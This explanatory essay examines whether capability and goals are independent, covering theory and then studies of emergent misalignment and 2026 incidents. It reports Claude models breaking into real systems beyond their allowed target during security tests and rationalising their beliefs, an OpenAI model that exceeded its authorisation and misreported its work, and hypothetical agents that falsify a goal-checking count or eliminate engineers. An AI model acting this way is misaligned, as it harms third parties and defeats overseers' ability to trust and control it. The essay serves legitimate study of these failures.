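The simplest example is the goal of being unintelligent. Armstrong allows that an agent at any level of intelligence could start with this goal, but it would not stay that intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. An agent may also have this goal indirectly, for example because it wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. Armstrong also describes an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A Gödel statement is a true statement that a particular system of reasoning cannot prove, so the agent could not prove it after becoming that being.

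An agent that wants to be unintelligent could still be dangerous for a while. If it wants to be unintelligent forever, and engineers repair it whenever its intelligence drops, it has a reason to get rid of the engineers before it lowers its intelligence, because it needs that intelligence to get rid of them.

Losing intelligence doesn't always defeat a goal. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. A machine with nothing difficult left to do might similarly save energy by giving up some of its intelligence.

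A capable machine could have an impossible final goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. Armstrong expects that it would quickly realize this meant proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. It would presumably never succeed, but it could be excellent at everything else, and it might take over a country's power stations to run the search.

### Goals too complex to store or evaluate

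Armstrong also excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. Even a goal about a small system can be too large to store. Suppose a control panel has 300 switches, each either on or off. They have 2<sup>300</sup> possible combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a machine's goal gave every combination its own arbitrary score, no memory could hold the scores. If the goal were to have as many switches on as possible, the machine would only have to count them.

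A machine with *N* bits of memory can distinguish at most 2<sup>*N*</sup> goals, but there are 2<sup>2<sup>300</sup></sup> ways to divide the 2<sup>300</sup> combinations into good and bad ones, so this limit rules out nearly every goal that a mathematician could define. However, nearly all of those goals are random lists that nobody would give a machine or expect it to acquire. A goal like making paperclips is simple enough to fit easily within the limit.

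Human values are a harder case. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) considers a machine that scores every possible arrangement of the particles in the universe by how good it is. There are too many arrangements to list (more than a googolplex), and most contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody knows how good they would be. People judge only the situations they meet, and a machine could do the same. But if being more complex makes a goal less likely, a machine is less likely to have human values than the goal of making paperclips.

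Some goals are short to state but impossible to evaluate. An example from Arbital is to make the hash of the universe's entire quantum state equal zero as often as possible, where a hash is a fixed-length number produced by scrambling data. A machine could easily store a description of this goal, but it couldn't measure its progress or work out which actions would help.

### Goals whose concepts turn out to be mistaken

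A goal refers to things in a system's picture of the world, and the system may later learn that those things don't exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an account of what exists.

Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that heat was an invisible fluid that flowed from hot things to cold ones. Suppose someone had built a machine whose final goal was to get as much of this fluid as possible into a warehouse. When the machine learned that there was no such fluid, it could respond in several ways:

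- It could drop the goal. Every outcome would then score zero, and it would have no reason to do anything.
- It could value heat energy instead.
- It could value high temperatures instead.

The last two responses lead to different actions. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about as much energy as heating a kilogram of water from 0 to 80 °C, but it doesn't raise the temperature. A machine that valued energy would be indifferent between melting the ice and heating the water, while one that valued temperature would heat the water. Energy is arguably the closer match to an amount of fluid, but the original goal doesn't include a requirement to look for the closest match.

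Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that it consists of moving particles. It argues that they should go on valuing warmth, because they still have it and now know what it consists of. But it doesn't predict that they will, and it accepts that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent. A desire for coherence therefore doesn't determine whether they keep valuing warmth.

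De Blanc proposes a way for an agent to translate its goal when its model of the world changes. Suppose the agent thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at one of the ends. A program searches for the way of matching new positions to old ones that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible.

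| New position | Old position that matches it |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right-hand end gets the full value of the old one, so the agent goes there. De Blanc finds this the most plausible answer, but says the agent might conceivably stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

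Other goals have less obvious translations. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, it would go to position 4 under the same table, because both positions are one step from the right-hand end. But an agent that had counted from the left would go to position 3. Nobody could have told the two agents apart while both believed there were four positions.

Tegmark describes a case in which an AI's goal refers to things that have no counterpart in its later model of the world. A designer gives the AI the goal of getting as many human souls as possible into heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls. It might then do nothing, or continue to encourage compassion. It might also decide that patterns of brain activity are close enough to souls, and a simulated paradise close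 enough to heaven, which would give it a reason to scan everyone's brain with or without their consent.

Learning could change this AI's goal even if it made no moral discovery. Häggström argues that a system judges a new goal by its old one, but this AI's old goal gives it no reason to prefer one option over another, because no option gets any souls into heaven.

However, the old goal loses its influence only if the AI is completely certain that souls don't exist. Suppose it still thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they do, in which case one plan would save 1,000 souls and another would save ten. Both plans score zero if there are no souls, but the first plan's expected score is still a hundred times higher, so the AI would probably carry on much as before.

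Most everyday goals also still make sense as knowledge improves. People still wanted socks after learning that wool is made of atoms, and a paperclip is still a piece of bent wire. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is right that a machine would have to keep translating "paperclip" into the terms of new theories, but this may not take much work.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining a goal in terms of the agent's sensory data, which stay the same when theories change. De Blanc objects that the agent might then manipulate those data instead of changing the world. Tegmark argues that the only goals certain to stay well defined as an AI learns are those defined by physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the computing capacity of the universe. None of these goals gives an AI a reason to keep people alive. Capable systems may not need such precise goals, since people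 get by with vague ones. But if better knowledge did lead systems to adopt precise goals, it could move them away from human values.

### Goals that training rarely produces

Some goals are easy to state and don't depend on a mistake, but are hard to train into a system. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, gives an example from Minecraft, a video game in which players explore, gather materials and make tools. Training an agent to beat the game by rewarding it only for doing so fails in practice. Rewarding it for exploring and gathering resources works much better.

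This is because an untrained agent almost never wins by accident. Suppose winning takes 20 steps in the right order, and the agent has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. It would win one game in 10<sup>20</sup>. At a million games per second, its first win would take about three million years on average. If the engineer rewards each correct step, the agent will earn its first reward within about ten games and can improve from there.

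The successful agent has learned to explore and gather, and may value both for their own sake. If so, it might go on gathering even when it already had everything it needed to win, like the agent in Salib's example that collected keys it could not use. The engineer could try to prevent this by stopping the extra rewards once the agent won often enough to learn from winning alone, but the agent might keep its earlier aims.

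Tegmark describes a similar result of evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but it gave people desires for sex and sweet food, which had usually served that end, rather than the goal of having as many descendants as possible. People now use contraceptives and drink diet soda, and few men are eager to become sperm donors, although that would spread their genes very efficiently.

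Taylor concludes that for almost any particular way of building agents, some goals lead to more capable agents than others. But Taylor accepts that a different design might suit every goal equally well, which would be enough for the weak form of the orthogonality thesis.

Armstrong suggests a way around the limits of training. Suppose survival is the only goal engineers can train a capable agent to have. They could combine the agent with a simple program that counts paperclips and would erase the agent if there were too few. The combined system would then pursue paperclips with all the agent's ability. But the agent would also have a reason to disable the program or falsify the count.

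In an earlier draft, Armstrong expected the range of likely goals to narrow as people learned how AI would be built. Just before the first such system appeared, it would be most likely either to have the goals its designers wanted or to fail in some specific way. By then, knowledge of the training method would be more useful than theories about all possible minds.

### Between independence and convergence

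Taylor's obliqueness thesis, named for a slanting line, lies between two simpler views. One is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, like the perpendicular axes of Bostrom's graph. The other is that greater intelligence leads all systems towards the same goals.

| View | What happens to final goals as intelligence grows |
|---|---|
| Strong orthogonality | They need not change, whatever they are |
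| Obliqueness | They tend to change, but not into the same goal for every agent |
| Diagonality | They converge on a single point |

One of Taylor's arguments against strong orthogonality concerns agents with mistaken concepts. If an agent's goals refer to things in its picture of the world, and intelligence changes that picture, then intelligence and goals are connected. Taylor also argues that coherent preferences are rare in agents of low intelligence, because they can't do the necessary calculations, and more common in agents of high intelligence.

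Another argument is that we cannot separate a system's beliefs from its values by its behaviour alone. Suppose one machine thinks there is a one in three chance of a flood that would cost it 12 units. Another thinks the chance is one in two, but cares half as much about everything that happens if there is a flood, including what it has spent. Both will build a flood barrier if it costs less than 4 units. If intelligence changes beliefs, and no clear line divides beliefs from values, intelligence presumably changes values too.

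Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about coherence. If two descriptions of a machine always predict the same behaviour, it makes no practical difference which one is right. The argument shows that the line between beliefs and values is partly a choice of description, but it doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would start acting as if it had a different goal.

Taylor uses logical induction as a model of how values might develop. This procedure assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It can end up giving almost any probability to a statement that can't be proved or disproved, but it keeps adjusting that probability to fit its other conclusions. Thinking might likewise change values without leading every thinker to the same ones. Taylor guesses that values come close to converging, but admits that it is unclear what this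 guess means.

Full convergence is harder to defend. A paperclip maximizer would try to protect its goal, and Armstrong points out that convergence requires every such attempt to fail, even when the machine knows its goal is at risk.

Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the results of possible actions. Someone could connect it to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and that AI would always choose the action the oracle predicted would make the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks such a maximizer is impossible must explain either why nobody could build the oracle or why nobody could connect it to that AI.

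In the comments on the draft, one reader suggests that an agent may need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability may also lead every agent to the same goal. For example, a philosopher who disliked arbitrary choices might decide that only pleasure and pain were not arbitrary. Armstrong asks in reply why philosophical ability should have this effect when nobody expects mathematical ability to have it. The suggestion is possible, but it needs an explanation of how philosophical ability would change an agent's goal.

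Competition could make goals converge even if reflection doesn't. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that the winners will value intelligence for its own sake. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* predicts that they will care only about continuing to exist, because an AI that didn't waste resources on paperclips would eventually displace one that did. A commenter on the first essay notes that ants are extremely successful without much intelligence, and that competition might favour huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly.

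These arguments hold only if competition continues. The first essay concedes that a machine with a silly goal might win early and suppress all its rivals, but argues that staying in control would still take great intelligence. That is probably true, but the machine could value its intelligence only as a means of staying in control.

### A limit on goals need not favour people

Suppose a training method is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 goals, ten of which would be good for people. The chance of a good goal is 1%. If capability rules out 500 of the harmful goals, the chance rises to 2%. If it rules out 490 harmful goals and all ten good ones, the chance falls to zero. Learning only that capability rules out half of all goals is therefore no reason to be more or less worried.

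Some limits can make worrying goals more likely. An agent that wants only to win at Minecraft has no reason to gather anything once it has won, but one that values gathering for its own sake may never stop. Training methods that reward useful intermediate steps could likewise unintentionally produce AI systems that want resources or influence for their own sake.

*the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes a more hopeful argument from Scott Aaronson, who says that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. But education may improve people because they already care about others and learn how to act on that concern. The same lessons could make a swindler more skilled at fraud. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) adds that even if people built machines capable of moral reasoning, nothing would guarantee that the machines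 shared our values.

A link between capability and values would be reassuring only if people found those values acceptable. A comment on *orthogonality is expensive* suggests how such a link could arise. If AI improved very slowly, the systems were not deceptive, and people deleted every system that tried to do harm, the friendlier systems would survive and improve. If the systems could hide their goals, the deletions would also favour the ones that hid them best.

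## Capability and harmful conduct together in trained AI systems

Language models allow a limited test of whether capability and good conduct go together. Researchers can make a model behave harmfully through training, then check whether it has kept its skills and its knowledge of itself. A model that kept both would show that at least one kind of capable system can have them and still behave harmfully, while if such training always ruined both, that would be some evidence that competence and bad goals are incompatible.

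The test measures conduct, which is weaker evidence than a final goal would be, because a model may recommend something cruel without any lasting aim behind it.

### Broad harm from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after someone trains a model on narrow flawed data. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that had a security hole the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model sometimes gave manipulative advice or endorsed harmful ideologies in conversations unrelated to code.

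Their main test was eight open-ended questions. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that a second model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30% on alignment and above 50% on coherence, so gibberish doesn't count. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time after the training and almost never before it.

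The insecure code alone did not cause the broad misalignment. A model trained on the same kind of code did not become broadly misaligned when the users in the training data said they needed it for a computer security class. Apparently the first model had learned what its examples implied about the character of whoever wrote them.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a misaligned model of this kind can still refuse a direct request for something harmful while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. This makes it different from a model that a user has tricked into ignoring its rules.

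Other narrow data have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, one fine-tuned on medical data, one on financial data and one on sports data. On 168 prompts from outside those fields, with eight answers to each, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. All three were also compared with the original model on the same 50 pairs of fixed answers, one harmful and one not. The medical and financial models each favoured the harmful answer more than the original model did in every pair, and the sports model did so in 49. The medical model had written the harmful answers, so this comparison may exaggerate how alike the three models are.

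About two-thirds of these models' answers were still not misaligned, which would be odd for a system steadily pursuing a harmful goal. Much of the error would count as variance on the measure Hägele and colleagues used in their "hot mess" study. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates depend heavily on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. They tested eight open-weight models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

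### Whether the models lose ability

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that larger models tended to become more severely misaligned after this training, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity across 12 open models. Only two of the models became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Other researchers have produced the effect in much smaller models, so there is no firm minimum size, but nothing in these results suggests that the greater capability of larger models protects them from harmful conduct. Larger models may be better at drawing general lessons from narrow examples, including bad lessons.

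The same study found that models mastered their narrow task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of task performance. So a model can learn the task without becoming broadly misaligned.

Skill at the narrow task is only a small part of capability, though, and the evidence about general ability is less clear. Domingues and colleagues warn that a loss of ability can look like misalignment on the usual tests. A model that has become worse at medicine will give some dangerous advice even if its aims haven't changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people. Tagade and colleagues conclude that later training repairs misaligned models partly by restoring general ability, which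 implies that the models had lost some.

Harmful fine-tuning often seems to reduce a model's abilities somewhat, but the model can still write coherent answers and do the task it was trained on. The loss could be a side effect of rough training on a small set of examples. Harmless fine-tuning can degrade a model too, so the loss doesn't show that harmful conduct and capability conflict.

### Models that call themselves harmful

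If knowing how it behaves led a system to behave better, models that behave badly would tend to be mistaken about themselves. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned some copies on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and others on the 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effects by training each copy on correct answers or secure code.

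At each stage they took three measurements. First, they gave the model 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or harmful advice, and scored the worst of ten answers to each. Second, they described situations and asked which of two actions it would prefer. Third, they asked it to rate itself on six scales, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. Sometimes they did this indirectly, for example by telling the model to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was good and in another if it was evil. The table gives average scores across the three sizes, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the most harmful score possible).

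| Training | Harmful answers | Harmful choices | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The more harmful models generally rated themselves as more harmful, even though nobody had shown them examples of their own behaviour. Across all 15 versions, the correlation between harmful answers and self-rating was 0.79.

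One possible explanation for these self-ratings doesn't involve self-knowledge. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might call itself evil because it would once have answered "good". That could explain some of the trivia models' ratings. It explains the code models' ratings less well, because those models were trained on bad programs rather than false answers and still rated themselves as more harmful than before.

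The self-ratings were less accurate after the repair. Models given both rounds of trivia training rated themselves at 0.14, not far above the originals, but their answers still scored 0.43. The gap came mainly from the two smaller model sizes. A developer relying on these self-ratings would have concluded that the repair had worked.

This need not conflict with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that ordinary models predict specific rates of their own behaviour poorly. A model could correctly report that its answers have become harmful in general and still be unable to predict how often it does any particular thing.

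The important result for the argument about goals is that the same model described itself accurately and behaved harmfully. Its description of itself as harmful evidently did not make it stop, but the experiment gave it little chance to change. It could not retrain itself, and it answered each question without first reflecting on its record. A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that self-knowledge improves a system only if the system can act on it over time. That reply narrows the claim, because a self-model would then leave bad goals unchanged in any system that lacked the means or the motive to revise them.

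### Models that lose track of who they are

Tagade and colleagues found evidence that points the other way. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B, on data known to cause emergent misalignment, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and, more surprisingly, unpopular tastes in art. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer. Most of the misaligned models gave many kinds, dozens in some cases, and often failed to name the company that made them.

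The misaligned models also became worse at recognizing their own writing. The researchers showed each model two summaries of a news article, one of which it had written. In nearly every case, harmful training reduced the model's accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing.

GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception on identity. It still gave consistent, correct answers about who it was, unless the researchers told it to reply in Python code, but it could no longer recognize its own writing. Together with Vaugrante and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model can correctly report who made it, and that its conduct has become worse, even when it can't recognize its own text. These are separate kinds of self-knowledge, and harmful training doesn't damage them all equally.

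The researchers then tested whether repairing a model's self-knowledge would also repair its conduct. They trained misaligned models to pick out their own summary from each of 2,000 pairs. They measured misalignment as the average of four scores: one for untruthful answers, one for the eight open-ended questions, and two for harmful decisions in invented workplace scenarios.

For GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular tastes, this average was 0.49, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Training it to recognize its own writing lowered the average to between 0.05 and 0.08, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. Facts about history or chemistry are not about the model, so the recovery did not require better self-recognition. On Qwen, self-recognition training was the weakest of the four treatments. *Persona Features Control Emergent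 Misalignment* had already found that a small number of correct answers could suppress the misalignment, even if from a different field.

The treatments differed more when the researchers applied them before the harmful training, as a kind of vaccination. All four treatments lowered GPT-4.1's average misalignment, but only self-recognition training improved all four scores. Correct financial and medical advice, for example, made the model less truthful while improving other scores. Training Qwen on correct financial or medical advice before the risky financial advice left it more misaligned than no preparation did. Self-recognition training was not always the most effective treatment, but it did not make the results substantially worse in any combination the researchers tried.

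They also tried to damage self-recognition. They used the same pairs of summaries but chose the "right" answer at random, so the model learned nothing about which text was its own. This increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed, both before and after harmful training. They take this as evidence that losing its identity helps make a model misaligned. But about half of the random labels were false, and Vaugrante and colleagues produced misalignment using only false answers to trivia questions, so the false labels may explain the increase. A comparison with random labels on a task unrelated to the model would help separate the two explanations.

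### Why this is a fact about assistants

Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment breaks up a model's good character instead of giving it a coherent bad one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different view. They summarise it as finding that a single pattern of internal activity resembling a toxic persona strongly controls the behaviour. Both could be partly right if a model adopts that persona only some of the time, which would fit a model whose answers are harmful in a quarter or a third of cases.

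If Tagade and colleagues are right that a stable sense of identity protects these models, the protection would come from the way companies make them. Developers take a network that can imitate almost any kind of writer and train it to play one character, a helpful assistant with a name and a maker. Because the model learns the name and the good conduct together, damage to one can easily damage the other. Strengthening the model's idea of who it is also strengthens its idea of itself as helpful.

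A developer could instead train a model to play a loyal agent of a criminal gang, with its own name and history. Training it to recognize its own writing might then make its criminal conduct more stable. A paperclip maximizer could likewise have a firm and accurate self-model that mainly describes it as a maker of paperclips. The experiments do not include such a system, so they cannot show that a strong self-model would improve its conduct.

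Some of Tagade and colleagues' results support this reading. Fine-tuning an ordinary GPT-4.1 on a misaligned model's descriptions of itself made it misaligned too, while descriptions from the original model had no similar effect. The content of a self-description therefore mattered more than having one. The researchers also found that removing the standing instruction that states a model's identity substantially reduced the misalignment caused by later harmful training. They suggest that a well-defined character gives harmful training a target. A clear identity may therefore help or hurt, depending on when it is present and on the context.

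### A test that turned out to be real

Researchers deliberately made the fine-tuned models harmful in the laboratory. Incidents in 2026 involved some of the most capable models, which nobody had trained to misbehave. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests.

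In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. They worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. In the case that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

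In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its later investigation made the conduct look less innocent. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output that the model had seen during the incident, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning only about 1% of the time. It failed to use the knowledge it had to recognize its surroundings.

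The model's stated beliefs also shifted to suit its actions. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked copies of the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had settled on its plan, about 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. When a copy admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, a copy lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to 1 or 2% without learning anything new.

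### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

A harmful act can come from a false belief, from giving too little weight to the harm, or from both. One way to tell is to correct the belief and see whether the act changes. Anthropic did this by replaying parts of each record with altered evidence.

| Model | Mistaken belief | What happened when researchers corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was part of the exercise | With clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked much less often |
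| An unreleased research model | The internet it had reached was a replica | With a statement in its reasoning that the target was real, it always stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was a simulation | With strong hints, it carried on as often as before; with a plain statement, it dropped that route |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to having simply misunderstood its situation. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the company was a permitted target, partly because it had the same name as the fictional one. But an agent that cared much about strangers' property would have checked this assumption, and Opus 4.7 almost never did.

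The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. It labelled 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while a fresh copy labelled 66% as real. When it later recognized a real company's name, it stopped, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued anyway, usually on the grounds that the target was simulated. It also admitted to biased reasoning when the researchers questioned it. So it could state a decent rule and describe its own bias, but neither ability reliably changed what it did.

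When the researchers gave this model the option to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. Part of the problem was therefore that the model had previously had no acceptable way to stop.

Mythos 5 provides the best evidence of a fault in what a model was pursuing. At one point in the record, evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model identified it as real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the harmful step stayed at about 45%. If the whole problem had been a false belief that the target was not real, weakening that belief should have reduced the harmful step more.

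But the model did give some weight to the harm. When a line of output stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the same route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. If an agent weighs outcomes consistently, and goes ahead when it is 90% sure that its target is real but stops when it is certain, then finishing the exercise must be worth between 90% and 100% as much to it as avoiding the damage. An agent that thought the damage a hundred times worse than failing the exercise would stop once the chance passed 1%. Mythos 5 probably did not calculate this precisely. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, so habit and momentum also played a part.

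Both faults were present and connected. The push to complete the task seems to have distorted how the model read the evidence, and the distorted reading then removed a reason to stop. Anthropic also found some signs in the model's internal activity that the model secretly knew the truth, but regards them as weak evidence. It found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempt to hide what had happened. The "wrong goal" here was a poor balance between the task and other people's interests.

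The incidents also bear on whether competence requires an accurate picture of the world. Mythos 5 did many difficult things while its written reasoning was wrong about the most basic fact of its situation. But the error probably hurt its chances of success. It broke into the systems of companies unconnected with the exercise and was still preparing another package when its time ran out. A more accurate model of its situation would have saved it some useless work, but it is unclear whether it would also have made the system more considerate.

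In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for another newer model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement. If so, the way companies train models of this ability considerably affects their behavior.

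### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says the company's researchers had raised concerns during testing. The company had expected the model to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

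Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about the work it had done (statement quoted in IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of both.

OpenAI had tested GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to see whether it would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack when facing a difficult or impossible task. It never did in these tests, whereas an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in products. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed different tests, but the results from the three models don't support the idea that conduct improves automatically as models advance. They don't show a steady decline either.

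Either fault could come from a wrong goal or a faulty model of the situation. An assistant that exceeds its instructions may have misunderstood what the user would allow, or it may have understood the limit and given it too little weight. An assistant that misreports its work may be trying to mislead the user, or it may be wrong about what it did. The second explanation is plausible because Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents greatly overestimated how many of their repairs were correct.

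OpenAI seems to favour deception over honest error as the explanation for the model's inaccurate reports. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Jain said the model showed what the company viewed as high levels of deception. Deception normally requires some grasp of the truth, since a system that sincerely misremembers its work is only mistaken. If OpenAI's description is right, the model knew more about its own actions than its reports showed, and improving that knowledge would not have made the reports honest.

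The public evidence is too limited to show what kind of fault explains GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct, but replays like Anthropic's would help. If the system stayed within its limits once someone stated them explicitly, its main fault would be a poor model of what users want. If it could list its actions accurately in private but left the unauthorized ones out of its report to the user, the fault would be in its goals.
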